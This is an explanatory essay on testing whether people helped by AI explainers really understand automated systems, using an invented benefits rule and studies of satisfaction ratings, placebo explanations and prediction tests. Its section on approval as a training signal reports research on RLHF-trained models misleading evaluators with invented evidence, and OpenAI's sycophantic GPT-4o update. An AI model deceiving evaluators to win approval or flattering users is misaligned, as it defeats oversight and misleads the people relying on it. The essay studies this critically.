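# Testing whether people helped by AI understand an automated system

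## What would it mean for a person to understand an automated system?

An automated system is a procedure that software runs wholly or mostly by itself and that ends in a decision or an action. It can be as small as a spam classifier or as large as a benefits office where programs check claims, calculate payments and stop any that look suspicious. These systems affect applicants, claimants and taxpayers, as well as the people whose job is to supervise the systems. Few people in either group can see how a given result came about.

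Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make automated systems understandable to people. Many of its methods mark the parts of an input that most influenced a classifier's output, such as the words in an email or the pixels in a photograph. A chatbot can give a looser kind of explanation, for example, when a claimant pastes in a letter from the benefits office and asks what it means. An AI explainer is an AI that describes or interprets another system for a person, and AI mediation is the use of one.

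A successful explainer improves a person's mental model, which is their working picture of how the system turns inputs into outcomes. That picture can be accurate, incomplete or wrong, and the person is badly placed to tell which. Researchers therefore separate perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand, from demonstrated understanding, which is how well they do on a test with right and wrong answers. The two often differ. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recall a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overestimated how much they understood. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note similar results for AI explanations, where users often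 feel they understand more than they can show on an objective task.

The gap matters more if whole institutions come to run on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose their influence over economies, cultures and states, without any AI seizing power, as AI takes over work that these institutions used to need people for. In their scenario, the law becomes too complex for citizens to follow, politicians ask AI systems what the law is, and human review of an automated decision may depend on more AI. They want AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough that people can find their own way through law and institutional processes. This is a stricter standard than having an AI explain the rules in words a citizen can follow, because they count rules that nobody can navigate without AI help as part of the loss. *Why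 do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanism behind their scenario. Whether or not the scenario is right, a claimant who feels well informed but can't tell what the benefits office will do next month has a problem.

### An invented benefit rule

An imaginary benefits office pays a household if its monthly income is below 1,500 plus 300 per child and its savings do not exceed 10,000. It freezes the household's file and payment if two successive income reports differ by more than 20% of the earlier figure.

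Suppose a mother of two has savings of 4,000 and reported an income of 1,600 last month. Her income limit is 2,100. If she reports 1,900 this month, the office pays, because the rise is just under 19%. If she reports 1,950, she is still below the limit, but the office freezes her file because the rise is about 22%. It also freezes her file if her income falls to 1,200, a drop of 25%, even though that is presumably when she needs the money most.

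Someone who knows the income and savings limits but has never heard of the freeze will be right about every household with a steady income and wrong about this one. That person has quite a good mental model. Whether it counts as understanding depends on what the understanding is for.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some define it by how a mind handles its own representations, which experimenters cannot observe. Speith and colleagues avoid this dispute by proposing that, in research on AI systems, understanding a system should mean having certain abilities with regard to it. They find the same approach in several fields. Philosophers of science list abilities such as predicting and drawing conclusions about similar cases, teachers test what pupils can do with the material, and engineers who study pilots and operators ask whether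 these people can predict what will happen next.

The proposal has six groups of abilities. Speith and colleagues illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants, including a woman called April, for a hiring manager. The abilities also apply to the invented benefits office.

| Ability | Hiring system | Invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The manager reads the output as "April ranks 10th" | The mother sees from the letter that the office has frozen her file |
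| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | She notices that the office counted one child instead of two |
| Predicting | A consultant expects April to rank well at this company | She expects a freeze if she reports 1,950 |
| Intervening | April adds information that she knows to be influential | She has her employer spread overtime pay over two months, so that no report jumps by more than 20% |
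| Explaining | The manager tells April why the system ranked her low | She tells a neighbour which rule stopped the payment |
| Designing | A developer specifies the parts of a fair and accurate ranking system | She could write a set of rules that does the same job |

The later abilities tend to be harder, though the order is not strict. A person may be able to explain how a result came about but lack the background knowledge to judge whether it was appropriate. Predicting means working forward from the facts of a case to the result, while intervening means working back from a desired result to the facts that would produce it. A person can learn to predict by watching many cases, with little idea of the mechanism, but usually needs some knowledge of which facts to change in order to intervene.

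Experiments support the idea that a person can be good at one of these abilities and worse at another. Baer and colleagues had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Some of those who predicted accurately later described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. In *Rules or Weights?*, a study with 340 participants, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that people were worse at changing a case to flip an AI's output than at predicting the output. A high score on one ability is therefore evidence of understanding, but understanding involves more than any single ability. Baer and colleagues interpret their own prediction scores this way.

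The abilities a person needs depend on what they are trying to do. April needs to judge whether her rejection was fair. An outside auditor has to assess the system's statistics across all applicants and predict whether its outputs will stay fair. A developer who finds unfairness must be able to change the system. For the mother in the benefits example, predicting and intervening probably matter most, and designing hardly at all.

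Speith and colleagues consider three objections to this account. One is that a person can understand something without being able to act on it. Somebody who cannot speak, for example, may understand a system perfectly but be unable to explain it. They largely grant this, but reply that they want a useful working concept rather than a definition of understanding itself. That seems fair for research, but it means a low score can reflect a poor test or a bad day as well as poor understanding.

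The opposite objection is that a person can pass a test without understanding the system, either by repeating an explanation or by guessing correctly when there are only two or three possible outputs. This is more troublesome when the explainer is an AI. Speith and colleagues answer that such parroting and lucky guessing don't really count as explaining or predicting, and that a careful test will expose them, for instance by having people put the explanation in their own words or make predictions across a range of altered cases. They also rule out self-reports, which cannot separate the sense of understanding from the ability. They allow, however, that a demanding philosopher may regard any measured ability as a "fallible proxy". A chatbot makes parroting very easy. A claimant with one open on her phone can produce a flawless paragraph about the 20% rule and retain none of it, and the chatbot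 can also reword the paragraph for her. Altered cases are a better safeguard, provided that the researchers have decided whether people may use the chatbot during the test.

The last objection comes from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who holds that research should aim directly at goals such as fairness and accountability and set aside the unclear notion of understanding. She is surely right for some purposes. An auditor can check whether the office pays the correct households without asking whether any claimant understands why. But if the worry is that people are losing their understanding of the institution, researchers need to measure that understanding.

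A rival account, in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023), distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep, and people need deep forms of both to gain agency. The distinction is useful because an explainer could easily supply one without the other. The claimant might learn which button to press but nothing about the rule, or learn the rule but not what to do. For testing, the two accounts are similar, because comprehension also has to show in something a person says or does.

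### Woodward's criterion

The abilities that philosophers list include answering questions about cases that did not happen. The philosopher of science James Woodward built an account of explanation around such questions, which gives a reason to think they test something deeper than recall.

On the older view, which Carl Hempel developed in the mid-twentieth century, explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances, which shows that it was to be expected. Woodward's *Explanation* describes the standard counterexamples. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, so it was to be expected that Mr Jones, who takes them, would not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

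Woodward traces both failures to the same cause. In a good explanation, changing the factors cited would change the result. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow by moving the lamp does not change the pole. Mr Jones would not get pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the requirement more formally. An explanation of why a quantity E has the value e needs a true causal generalization, E = f(C), and the actual value c of C, which together imply e. It must also show how E would change if C took other values, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

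Suppose the office writes to the mother of two, "We have frozen your file under our income verification procedure." The sentence is true, and anyone who knows the procedure would have expected the freeze. But she can't work out from it what would have happened if she had reported 1,900 or had smaller savings. If the office instead told her that her income rose by 22% and that it freezes any file with an income change above 20%, she could answer both questions and many others.

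Generalizations also hold only over some range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far and breaks. Similarly, the explanation "The office pays you because your income is below 2,100" holds for a family with two children, modest savings and steady earnings, but fails when earnings jump. A person's mental model is also accurate only over some range, and asking only about familiar cases will not show where that range ends.

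Woodward's criterion applies to explanations, however, and a reader may not understand a good explanation. One criticism of his view is that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, the most detailed description always seems to be best. By that standard, the benefits office could do no better than publish its source code, which answers every question about how the program treats a case but which hardly any claimant could use. A test of people's understanding should count the what-if questions they can answer after reading the explanation, regardless of how many the text could answer in principle.

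### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Researchers must also decide how closely a test should resemble real life. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that work on interpretable models relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted evaluations into three levels.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call an evaluation application-grounded when real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers measure whether the explanations improve the doctors' work, such as by helping them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. In a benefits office, this kind of study would involve claimants with their own files or caseworkers with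 live appeals. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they give the strongest evidence.

Human-grounded tests keep the people and simplify the task. Lay volunteers might learn the invented benefit rule and then answer questions about made-up households. The researcher controls everything and can recruit many more people, but the test leaves out the stakes and the pile of old letters. Prediction tasks belong at this level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person has to give the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the office wrongly refuses a household, "refuses" is the right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a task in which people pick the better of two explanations, but that task measures preference and belongs with perceived understanding.

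Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people, such as a count of the factors a model uses, on the assumption that fewer factors are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model being evaluated. But according to Baer and colleagues, most work in machine learning relies on such scores, and user studies are comparatively rare. Their own experiment tested one of these scores, the degree to which an explanation correctly reflects what drives the AI's decision, and found that not every improvement in it made people better at predicting the AI.

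Experiments with people repeatedly use four kinds of test, all of which have right answers, unlike ratings of satisfaction or trust. In forward prediction, a person says what the system will output for a new case, such as a household with one child, a steady income of 1,700 and savings of 3,000. In a what-if question, the person says how the output would change if a fact of the case were different, for example whether the office would still have frozen the mother's file if her earlier report had been 1,700. In error detection, the person tells wrong outputs from right ones, whether they come from the system or from the explainer. For example, the mother might have to spot the mistake when a chatbot assures her that a fall in income never leads to a freeze. In an intervention test, the person must act on the system to bring about a stated result, such as keeping the payments coming through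 a month of heavy overtime.

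## What do satisfaction, trust and agreement tell us?

Tests of prediction, what-if reasoning, error detection and intervention take work to build, because someone has to write the cases and work out the right answers. Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them or whether they trust the system is much easier, and so is counting how often they agree with it. A researcher can collect all of this without knowing whether the participants were right.

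### How researchers measure them

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. It is a short questionnaire for people who have just used a system and read its explanations. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, so the scale mostly measures perceived understanding. In the 2023 version, published in *Measures for explainable AI*, people rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. One statement is "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Others are about whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the person's goals.

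The mother in the invented benefits example could strongly agree with all seven statements and still not know that a 20% change in income freezes her file. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in two ways. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 practitioners judged all but one of the draft statements useful or essential. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30. The gap was large but, with only eight raters, not statistically significant (p < .08, when the usual limit is .05). Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The bad explanations were sparse, partly wrong and contained irrelevant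 details. Raters who can spot those flaws may not notice when a fluent, accurate explanation is uninformative.

Trust questionnaires work in much the same way. The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has eight statements, including "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well" and "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." The second records a person's opinion of how predictable the outputs are, which a forward prediction test would measure directly. A high trust score is not good in itself, because mistrust can be justified. Two claimants may trust their chatbots equally even though one chatbot is reliable and the other makes up rules.

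Researchers measure agreement by counting how often people accept, follow or approve an output, or by asking them how far they agree. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) combined several of these measures. Participants read a short text, a question and a virtual agent's explanation, rated their understanding and agreement, and chose one of four answers. At the end, they filled in a standard trust survey. Because the questions had right answers, the researchers could compare the ratings with participants' performance. Many evaluations include only ratings. Public bodies also collect ratings, as the British government did for its chatbot GOV.UK Chat.

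Asking for more kinds of rating may not add much information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. Each explanation described what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Ratings of completeness, consistency, feasibility and trust mostly rose and fell with overall satisfaction, so a questionnaire that includes them all may be measuring one general impression several times.

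Most explainable-AI papers don't even report user ratings. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated a method with users. On any of these figures,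 most papers that propose an explanation method do not test whether it explains anything to users.

The 128 evaluations varied in quality. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many evaluations only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one.

### Placebo explanations

The invented office's letter about its "income verification procedure" is close to a placebo explanation, text that sounds like an explanation but adds no information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. If satisfaction ratings track understanding, people should give a placebo lower ratings than a real explanation.

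*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with US Social Security, the public pension. People who file for it later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best filing age depends on how long they will live. For married couples, it also depends on the difference between the spouses' benefits. The researchers recruited 189 people online, hardly any of whom called themselves experts, and split them into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten made-up households, choosing filing ages to maximize the total payout. After each choice, they saw the best ages, which came from an online calculator, and how many years off their own choices were.

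One group got nothing more. The second also got a placebo explanation from an "AI agent", for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third got a real explanation of the same case, that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then worked through ten new households without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy. This was in effect a forward prediction test, because the right answer was whatever the calculator would recommend.

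| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Real explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group with real explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = .0025) and earned larger bonuses (p = .0075). It also earned larger bonuses than the group with no explanations (p = .04), but the difference in error between those two groups was not significant (p = .07). The placebo group did about as well as the group with no explanations. Real explanations helped, but the error was only about a third of a year per choice smaller than with no explanations, and people were still off by two and a half years on average.

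The ratings did not show this difference. Average satisfaction with the agent differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between people given real explanations and people given empty ones (p = .048 for equivalence). However, two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoying the agent, and only one was about its explanations. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference between the groups (p = .09) nor equivalence. A larger study might find that people notice slightly when an explanation is empty.

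Shymanski and colleagues had expected people to prefer the placebo to no explanation at all, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their practice session. Satisfaction ratings varied very little with what people had been given to read, so the result doesn't show that any explanation pleases people.

Some ratings did correlate with performance. Participants with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations more helpful (r = −0.32), although satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error. But participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have been crediting the explanations for results they already knew. Similarly, a claimant may well rate the office's chatbot highly because their payment arrived on time.

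Trust and agreement seem to have a similar weakness. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised trust in a recommender of healthy choices as much as real ones did. Shymanski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when given placebo explanations than when given none.

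### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they can explain how things work in more detail than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta).

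One suggested cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. A claimant who has filed monthly income reports for years may feel she understands the benefits office when she only understands how to fill in the form. AI explainers could add to the problem. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

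Public policies resemble benefit rules more closely than zips do. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how certain policies worked. Afterwards the participants thought they understood the policies less well, and their attitudes were more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect.

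The result about attitudes has not held up. FORRT's replication record for the study lists two later papers, both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three replications with more than 1,000 people in all. As in the original study, explaining a policy lowered people's perceived understanding, but it did not moderate their positions. Walker and colleagues (2023) found more extreme positions among people who had set out their understanding. The relevant result for testing explainers is the drop in perceived understanding, which the larger replications also found. But that drop can't be relied on to change what people think of an institution.

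In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI's predictions. Participants played private lenders on a lending website, where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanations showed facts about the borrower, such as credit history or number of dependents, in red if they raised the predicted risk and in blue if they lowered it. Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 did the study online on their own. Both groups rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at each stage.

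| After this stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Alone online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated their understanding above 4 on average before they had seen any explanations. Chromik and colleagues had told them that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts, which would be hard to work out from five minutes with a table of 16 loans. The average rose by about 0.4 after the explanations, though some of that increase could come from spending more time with the system.

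Participants' confidence fell when they had to write an explanation, though the effect was clear only when a moderator was present, and it fell in both groups when they saw their results. Taking the test did not lower confidence much, and the moderated group's average rose slightly. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated themselves lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, against a chance level of 1.86.

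A rating that people give straight after reading an explanation is therefore likely to be too high. Researchers could ask for the rating after people have seen their test results, but by then the researchers also have those results and hardly need the rating. Outside a study, most people never get any results, since organisations such as the benefits office don't test whether claimants correctly predicted what they would do.

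### Approval as a training signal

Ratings cause a further problem if developers use them to train the AI explainer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people approve of explanations that merely sound right, training could make the explainer produce more of them.

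Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with language models that were small for the time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to check it. The researchers counted an output as approved if an evaluator was more than 50% confident in it, then compared approval with whether the output was correct.

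Training the models raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the stories, depending on the setup, and by 14 points on the programs, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became worse at catching mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the story setups, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented evidence that people found convincing.

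Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found serious flaws, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the story. When they repeated one of the story setups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

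This critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the point about approval much less. The evaluators were real people who could read the whole story, and they approved of more answers even though the answers were no better. Anyone who looked only at approval would have concluded that the models had improved, whatever made them so persuasive.

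OpenAI made roughly that mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. The company thinks the user ratings probably contributed, along with other changes. An explainer trained this way might tell a claimant that her complaint about the office is justified, and she would probably give it a thumbs-up.

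### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still an easy way to find out whether an explanation is usable, which matters because people learn little from a text they give up on. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. If ratings fall as a letter gets longer, a designer may have reason to shorten it, as long as she checks that the shorter letter still includes the rule. Low ratings are probably more informative than high ones. OpenAI still considers user feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

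Ratings may also indicate whether people are willing to engage with an explainer. In the lending study, moderated participants spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, against about four for those working alone, and their predictions were closer to the AI's. This suggests that effort matters, but the study does not show that satisfied people try harder. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that explanations can stifle curiosity if they overwhelm people with detail or make it hard to ask questions, and offers a short checklist of reasons someone might want an explanation. Researchers interested in engagement could record how long people spend with the explainer and whether they come back.

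The strongest reason to use ratings is that they can measure felt legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that an institution has the right to decide about them and has treated them fairly. No prediction test can measure this, so researchers have to ask people directly. Felt legitimacy matters for its own sake, and also because a claimant who thinks the institution is arbitrary may not appeal even when she would win.

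But an empty explanation can also make a decision feel legitimate. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which placebo explanations made decisions to remove online comments seem less biased when the moderator was human, but not when it was an AI. A benefits office should ask claimants whether they feel fairly treated, but report the answers separately from how many know what would freeze their payments.

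## Can people predict what the system will do?

The benefits office could use a forward prediction test to find out how many claimants know what would freeze their payments. These tests suit automated systems because researchers can get the right answers by running every case through the system.

### How the test works

In the training phase, people see one case at a time, for example a household's size, income, savings and last income report. They guess the output, then find out what the system did. Some also get an explanation. After perhaps ten or twenty cases, the test begins, with new cases and no feedback. The score is the share of answers that match the system's output.

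The test cases have to be new because people can remember old ones, and because many explanations give away the output. Someone who reads "We refuse households like this one because their income is too high" can predict the result for that household without understanding the system. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that three earlier studies had used the same cases for the explanations and the test.

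People also learn from examples alone, so researchers can't tell how much an explanation helped unless they know what people would have scored without it. Hase and Bansal measured this baseline for two classifiers, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000. Undergraduates studied 16 examples of a classifier's outputs without explanations and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again.

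The explanations helped very little. Students were right about 70% of the time before seeing any, and none of the five kinds made a statistically significant difference. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.7. When Hase and Bansal pooled these results with those of a second test, which used what-if questions, one method, LIME, improved accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. LIME lists the features that pushed the output one way or the other, with a weight for each. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings from students but produced no clear gain. The study was small, with 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and data, so it could easily have missed modest benefits.

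Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. That seems too strong, since the students had also looked at the examples a second time. A separate group that never gets explanations avoids this problem. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) included such a group in an experiment with 335 people. People who had trained with explanations generally predicted better than those who had never seen any, even when the explanations were no longer on the screen, but the pattern varied with the data. The before-and-after design is still used, for instance in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers.

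### Why 85% can be a bad score

Suppose the invented benefits office pays 85 of every 100 households, refuses 5 because of their income or savings, and freezes 10. A claimant who answers "paid" every time scores 85% without knowing any of the rules. If the researchers choose test cases so that half are paid and half are not, the same claimant scores 50%.

Researchers can also correct the score for chance:

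chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance here is the score that the best uninformed strategy would earn, which is 0.85 on the first set of cases and 0.50 on the second. Weather forecasters call a score measured relative to a reference strategy like this a skill score. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016) explains that a skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference strategy, and a negative score is worse.

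A claimant who knows the income and savings limits but has never heard of the freeze is right about the 85 paid households and the 5 refused ones, so she scores 90%. Her chance-corrected score is only (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.15, or about 0.33. On the balanced set, with refusals and freezes in the same proportion as before, her accuracy falls to about 67%, but her corrected score is still about 0.33 because she still identifies a third of the households that won't get their money.

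Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts, which were right 96.6% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert proposed one of the first scores that subtracted the correct forecasts expected by chance.

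However, the correction depends on what counts as chance. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley a corrected score of 36%, measured against someone who forecasts tornadoes at random but as often as he did. Measured against someone who never forecasts a tornado, he would score about −86%, even though he correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and that person would have missed them all. It is therefore safest to report accuracy separately for each outcome. A benefits office, for example, should want to know how many freezes claimants can foresee, whatever their overall score.

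Balanced sets also have a drawback. A claimant who expects the office to pay most households is right about the real office, but that expectation lowers her test score unless the researchers tell her the set is balanced. Hase and Bansal told their students this and checked that they had understood.

### Predicting the system or just the right answer

Someone can also score well by working out what the system ought to do. If a film review is glowing, a person can guess that the classifier labelled it positive without knowing anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore made sure the classifier was right in only half of the cases, so that always giving the true answer would score 50%. A test on the benefits office would similarly need households for which the software doesn't follow the published rules, if there are any.

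This precaution has become more important as researchers replace human test-takers with language models to save money. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, again with the classifier wrong half the time. On several datasets, the models matched more than 70% of the outputs when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved their scores only slightly.

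Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0" makes it impossible to solve the task directly, but creates another shortcut. The best explanation in that version of the test revealed only which name belonged to which label, not how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong and always testing an uninformative explanation of this kind for comparison. Their results concern language models, but a person who knows the subject could take the same shortcut.

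### What happens when explanations are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues removed this shortcut with a line-chart task in which outside knowledge was useless. Each chart was a random wiggle with an extra peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) added. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out. A coloured band showed which stretch of the line the simulated AI had used. The band did not reveal the class, so people still had to look at the line under it and work out that the direction of the bump mattered.

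The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The researchers split the participants into four groups and shifted the band sideways so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Both classes were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

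| Correctness of explanation | People | Mean accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .38 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .25 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .09 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .05 | 2 |

People with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones. Performance had little room to fall further between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. They could not tell whether lowering correctness from 100% to 85% made a difference. This suggests that explanations stop being useful somewhere between 100% and 70% correct, at least for this task.

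With fully correct explanations, the average score was 69%, but few participants scored close to that. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, while many of the others were close to guessing. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, so an evaluation should report how many people reach a useful level of accuracy as well as the mean.

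It is unclear why so many people failed despite having a perfect explanation. Some may have misunderstood what the band was for. When asked about the AI's pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the line. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one, or whether a badly placed band distracts people or just doesn't help them.

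Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, where the average score was barely above chance, 37% agreed. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct (r = .28 to .43, depending on the statement), and in the other groups most of the correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below 80%. These results are exploratory and come from small groups, but if they hold up, ratings are least informative about the people who most need help.

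### Seven ways of using an explanation

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the same three researchers who wrote *CoAX*, studied how people use an explanation to make a prediction. An AI sorted wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes such as alcohol or height. One group saw weights, where each attribute's value is multiplied by a fixed factor and the sign of the total gives the answer. A second group saw rules, shown as a flowchart with a cut-off at each branch, and a third saw a mixture.

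The researchers first had 24 students think aloud while predicting the AI's output and while changing one attribute to flip the output. The researchers identified seven strategies that the students used.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplied the values by the factors and roughly added up the biggest results |
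| Predict | Weights | Feature attribution | Skipped the sums and remembered which way each attribute pushes |
| Predict | Rules | Traversal | Followed the flowchart from the top, checking each cut-off |
| Change | Weights | Inverse calculation | Worked out how far an attribute had to move to change the sign of the total |
| Change | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moved an influential attribute until a flip seemed likely |
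| Change | Rules | Threshold crossing | Moved an attribute past a cut-off in the flowchart |
| Change | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

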